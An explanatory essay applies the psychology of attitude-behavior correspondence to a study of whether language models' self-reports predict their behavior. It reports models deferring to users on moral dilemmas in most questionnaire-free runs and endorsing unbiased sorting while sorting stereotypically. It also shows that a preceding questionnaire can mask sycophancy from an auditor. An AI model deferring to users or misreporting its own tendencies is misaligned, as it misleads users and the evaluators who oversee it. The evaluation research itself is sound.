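Psychologists who study attitudes had a dispute similar to the one over traits. By the late 1960s they had published at least 45 studies that compared people's attitudes with their behavior, and in 1969 Allan Wicker concluded that the correlations were rarely above .30. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, replied that a correlation depends on how well the two measures match. They described attitudes and behavior by four elements, which were the action, its target, the context and the time. An attitude toward the church specifies only a target, while giving ten dollars to the church at next Sunday's service specifies all four. In the research they reviewed, strong correlations appeared only when the attitude and the behavior matched in at least target and action.

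Under this matching principle, which psychologists call the principle of compatibility, a broad attitude should predict a broad pattern of behavior and a narrow attitude should predict a narrow act. A researcher can fix a mismatch by changing the breadth of either measure. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) treats averaging over acts as a special case of the principle, in which the researcher broadens the behavior measure.

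In a 1974 study, Fishbein and Ajzen measured attitudes toward religion with several questionnaires and asked people which of 100 religious behaviors they performed. The attitudes mostly predicted individual behaviors poorly but correlated .61 to .71 with an index of all 100. If the behaviors correlated .10 with one another on average, the composite formula implies that an attitude correlating .65 with the index would correlate about .21 with a single behavior.

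The participants reported their own behavior, so a wish to seem devout could have raised both scores. Studies that recorded actual behavior are less open to this objection. Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, gave 44 residents of a town a questionnaire on the environment and then, over eight months, various chances to act on their views. Their attitudes correlated only .29 on average with single acts, and more strongly with a combined index. In another study, students' attitudes toward a proposed exam correlated .34 to .43 with three separate acts, such as signing a petition against it, and .60 with the three combined.

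Measuring a narrower attitude also improves the prediction of a single behavior. A meta-analysis by Stephen Kraus covered eight studies that varied how closely the attitude measure matched the behavior and held everything else constant. General attitudes correlated .13 with a single behavior, and attitudes toward that behavior correlated .54 with it.

### From intention to act

The theory of planned behavior, which Ajzen developed from earlier work with Fishbein, explains what a narrow questionnaire should ask. In this theory, the immediate cause of an act is the intention to do it. That intention depends on the person's attitude toward the act, the social pressure they feel to do it (the subjective norm) and how able they think they are to do it (perceived behavioral control). Someone who thinks jogging is healthy, whose friends expect them to jog and who has free mornings will probably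 intend to jog, and will then probably do so.

In several meta-analyses that Ajzen and colleagues cite, intentions correlate with behavior at between .45 and .62. But intentions can also be too broad to predict a specific behavior well. Managers' intentions to exercise over the next year correlated only .21 with how often they did one particular prescribed exercise.

To predict behavior, an intention also has to last until the person acts. In research on condom use, intentions correlated .60 with behavior a month later and .12 with behavior a year later. Students' intentions to study over a vacation correlated .58 with their behavior if the intentions had stayed stable, and .08 if they had not. For a language model, the continuity of an intention breaks when the conversation ends.

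### Broad and specific questions for 11 models

In June 2026, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, from the same group as *The Personality Illusion*, tested this remedy on 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, all since superseded. It used much the same tasks as the earlier paper: 20 rounds of the card game, confidence ratings for 30 answers, six word-sorting tests of implicit bias, and 52 moral dilemmas to measure sycophancy.

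Before each task, a model answered either a 44-item Big Five questionnaire or 13 statements based on the theory of planned behavior. These statements named a strategy for the coming task, such as "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently." Each task had two strategies, and the model rated them in separate runs. The prompts contained no instruction to act on the answers.

The researchers again ran each model under 27 settings with two strategies, giving 54 observations per model and task. For each model, they correlated the questionnaire answers with a score for how well the behavior fitted the strategy in the questionnaire. The table gives these correlations, averaged across models, when the questions and the task shared a conversation.

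| Task | The two strategies | Specific questions | Best Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Calibrate confidence, or keep it stable | .67 | .07 |
| Sycophancy | Judge independently, or defer when uncertain | .47 | .06 |
| Card game | Avoid losses, or seek gains | .22 | .06 |
| Implicit bias | Sort without bias, or sort by fast intuition | −.59 | −.03 |

The figures for specific questions come from attitude statements for honesty and intention statements for the other tasks. The average for the first three tasks is .40 when the other kinds of statement tested are included. The Big Five did no better than chance. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, only three gave a significant correlation, and only one of those was in the expected direction.

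### Two strategies, two clusters

The .40 correlation is in the range found for people's intentions, but it reflects differences within each model rather than differences between people. Much of it can come from the contrast between the two strategies.

Suppose a model always rates independent judgment 6 out of 7 and deference 2 out of 7, and stands by its answer 80 percent of the time, so that its behavior fits the first strategy in 80 percent of cases and the second in 20 percent. Over 54 observations, ratings and behavior will correlate almost perfectly, but only because the model gives the higher rating to the strategy it follows more often. If it stood by its answer 20 percent of the time, the correlation would be close to −1. This helps explain why the correlations for single models were so extreme, ranging for honesty from .97 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −.73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

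The published plots fit this explanation. In three of the four tasks, the observations form two separate clusters, one for each strategy. The card game is the only task where behavior also rises with self-report inside each cluster.

A stricter analysis subtracts the scores for one strategy from the scores for the other under the same setting, which removes any general tendency to agree. In the card game, the correlation between the difference in stated intentions and the difference in cards turned over was .46, up from .22 in the original analysis. For sycophancy, the correlation fell to −.02. The honesty strategies aren't opposites, so the analysis doesn't suit them. The best evidence that answers to specific questions correlate with behavior comes from the card game, where the original correlation was the weakest.

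The Big Five questionnaire doesn't mention any strategies, so within a model its scores could correlate with behavior only through small differences between settings. Those differences were mostly noise. When the researchers repeated the same setting in another conversation, the two sets of Big Five scores correlated only .01 to .10, compared with .33 to .62 for the specific questions. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is asymmetric and defends this by saying that it set out to test specificity. That is fair, but it means the gap between .40 and .07 is weak evidence of how the two questionnaires would compare across different models.

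Noise is only part of the explanation. When the researchers gave the models 30 different personas, openness scores became much more repeatable (.61), but they still correlated only weakly with behavior in the same conversation: .21 in the card game, −.08 in the honesty task and .09 in the bias test. A positive figure means the correlation is in the direction expected from research on people.

### The same questions in a separate conversation

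People who deploy a model rarely give it a questionnaire at the start of every conversation, so the researchers also ran the questions and the tasks in separate conversations with the same settings. The last two columns of the table show how strongly self-reports and behavior correlated between the shared and the separate conversations.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Self-report repeats | Behavior repeats |
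|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

The correlation for sycophancy disappeared. The drop in the card game's correlation could be due to chance, but the correlation was already weak and little of it remained. Honesty held up best, although its correlation of .53 is not typical of individual models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between .86 and .97, while seven others had correlations of .15 or below. Over all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a reliably positive correlation.

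The negative result for implicit bias barely changed. The researchers compare it to findings in people, where an effort to suppress bias sometimes goes with more of it. A simpler explanation is that models endorsed unbiased sorting and then sorted words in stereotyped ways whichever strategy the questionnaire had named, so their behavior matched the strategy they had endorsed less strongly. Between models, the relation was close to zero, and weakly positive (.16) in the stricter analysis, so the result doesn't show that the models that endorsed unbiased sorting most strongly were the most biased. A company that relied on the self-reports would still be misled, because models that endorsed unbiased sorting did not sort that way.

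Personas did not restore the overall correlation in any model that had lost it. They made self-reports more repeatable in three quarters of the model-task combinations, but the correlation for sycophancy rose only to .09 and the correlation for honesty fell to .38.

### When the questions change the behavior

A language model generates each response from the whole conversation so far. If the model has already said that it intends to judge independently, the easiest continuation may be to do so. Its self-report and behavior then agree because it is following its earlier answers, even if it would have acted differently without them.

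The average behavior of the models shows how large this effect was.

| What came before the task | Gave in to the user | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 55% | 8.9 |
| Big Five questionnaire | 17% | 13.2 |
| Questions about judging independently or avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| Questions about deferring or seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |

Questions about seeking gains more than doubled the number of cards, though they covered only the model's view of that strategy. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which has no items about dilemmas or card games, cut sycophancy by more than two thirds. An auditor who gave a questionnaire and then tested for sycophancy in the same conversation could conclude that a model hardly ever gives in, when it gives in to more than half of users in conversations without a questionnaire.

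The researchers' test of whether behavior repeats supports the same conclusion. Behavior in the two kinds of conversation was almost identical for implicit bias (.98), partly similar for honesty and the card game, and unrelated for sycophancy. For Qwen3 235B, the sycophancy correlation was −.96. The model usually gave in when it was given the task alone, but mostly stood firm after the questionnaire. The self-reports for sycophancy were fairly repeatable (.59), so their correlation with behavior collapsed mainly because the behavior changed.

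The researchers conclude that self-reports can predict behavior across conversations only when something outside the prompt, such as training, fixes the behavior. But their test compares behavior with and without a preceding questionnaire, so a low correlation shows only that the questionnaire changed the behavior. A model could still be equally sycophantic in every conversation without a questionnaire. Running the task in two fresh conversations would test this.

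Asking people questions can also change what they do. Ajzen and colleagues report that people who explicitly committed to returning a short survey were more likely to return it. In ActTraitBench, models' self-reports and decisions were closer when both came from the same conversation. A correlation measured within one conversation therefore helps predict behavior only if the questions will also be part of the conversation in deployment.

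### Which remedy suits which use

The study compared Big Five scores with one task at a time. Under the matching principle, such broad scores are expected to predict single tasks poorly, so the study doesn't show that they would also fail against a composite of tasks. Averaging its four tasks wouldn't test this either, for the same reason as in *The Personality Illusion*. A fair comparison would give several dozen models both questionnaires and a battery of tasks for each trait, then correlate the broad scores with the composites and the specific answers with the matching tasks.

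The study's comparisons between models are only weak evidence of what such a test would find. Models that described themselves as more neurotic turned over fewer cards, as expected. The only other significant result among eight pairs of trait and task was opposite to the expected direction, and both results come from just 11 models. The larger studies by Contreras and by Taubenfeld and colleagues came closer to matching broad scores with broad behavior, and they found little relation. The case for broad questionnaires is therefore unproven, but these studies don't refute it.

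Defenders of narrow questions argue that they are a more direct way to learn about a specific behavior. A bank that wants a model to advise on investments needs to know how much risk the model will recommend, and a neuroticism score would be an indirect way to find out even if it were valid. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* recommends specific questions whenever the target behavior is known in advance, with the questions and the behavioral task in separate conversations. The paper's project page adds that researchers should validate the questionnaire, the task and the conversational setting together.

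Matching the questions to the behavior doesn't guarantee a good prediction, however. The models Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted their own behavior poorly even when they were given the exact test questions, and the models in AgentHabit were wrong about half of their own habits. Specific questions avoid the problem of an overly broad questionnaire, but they still depend on the model reporting its own behavior accurately.

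Researchers who can describe a behavior precisely enough to ask a narrow question about it can often test it directly instead. The whole experiment with 11 models took about 103,000 requests and cost about $200. For a card game or a disagreement with a user, a direct test is cheap and doesn't depend on the model's self-knowledge. Narrow questions could save more money when each trial is expensive, as with an agent that works on a project for days. Even then, researchers have to run enough trials on enough models to show that the answers predict anything, and repeat the check for each new behavior.

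For a model with one known job, the best choice is to test it directly on that job. If testing costs too much, specific questions about the job may be a substitute. A claim that a model is agreeable or cautious in general needs a broad score and a composite of varied tasks, because answers about a single activity, such as card games, can't support it. Evaluating a general-purpose assistant also requires both, because nobody can list all its future uses.

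Many practical questions concern behavior broader than a single act but narrower than a whole trait, and for these the two remedies work together. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model gives in when users object without offering a reason. The questionnaire would ask about that tendency without mentioning a particular topic. The behavioral measure would average the model's responses to objections about medicine, history, computer code and moral dilemmas, each in a fresh conversation. This average reduces task-specific variance as a broad battery does, but the developer doesn't have to assume that giving in to users belongs to the same trait as politeness or generosity.
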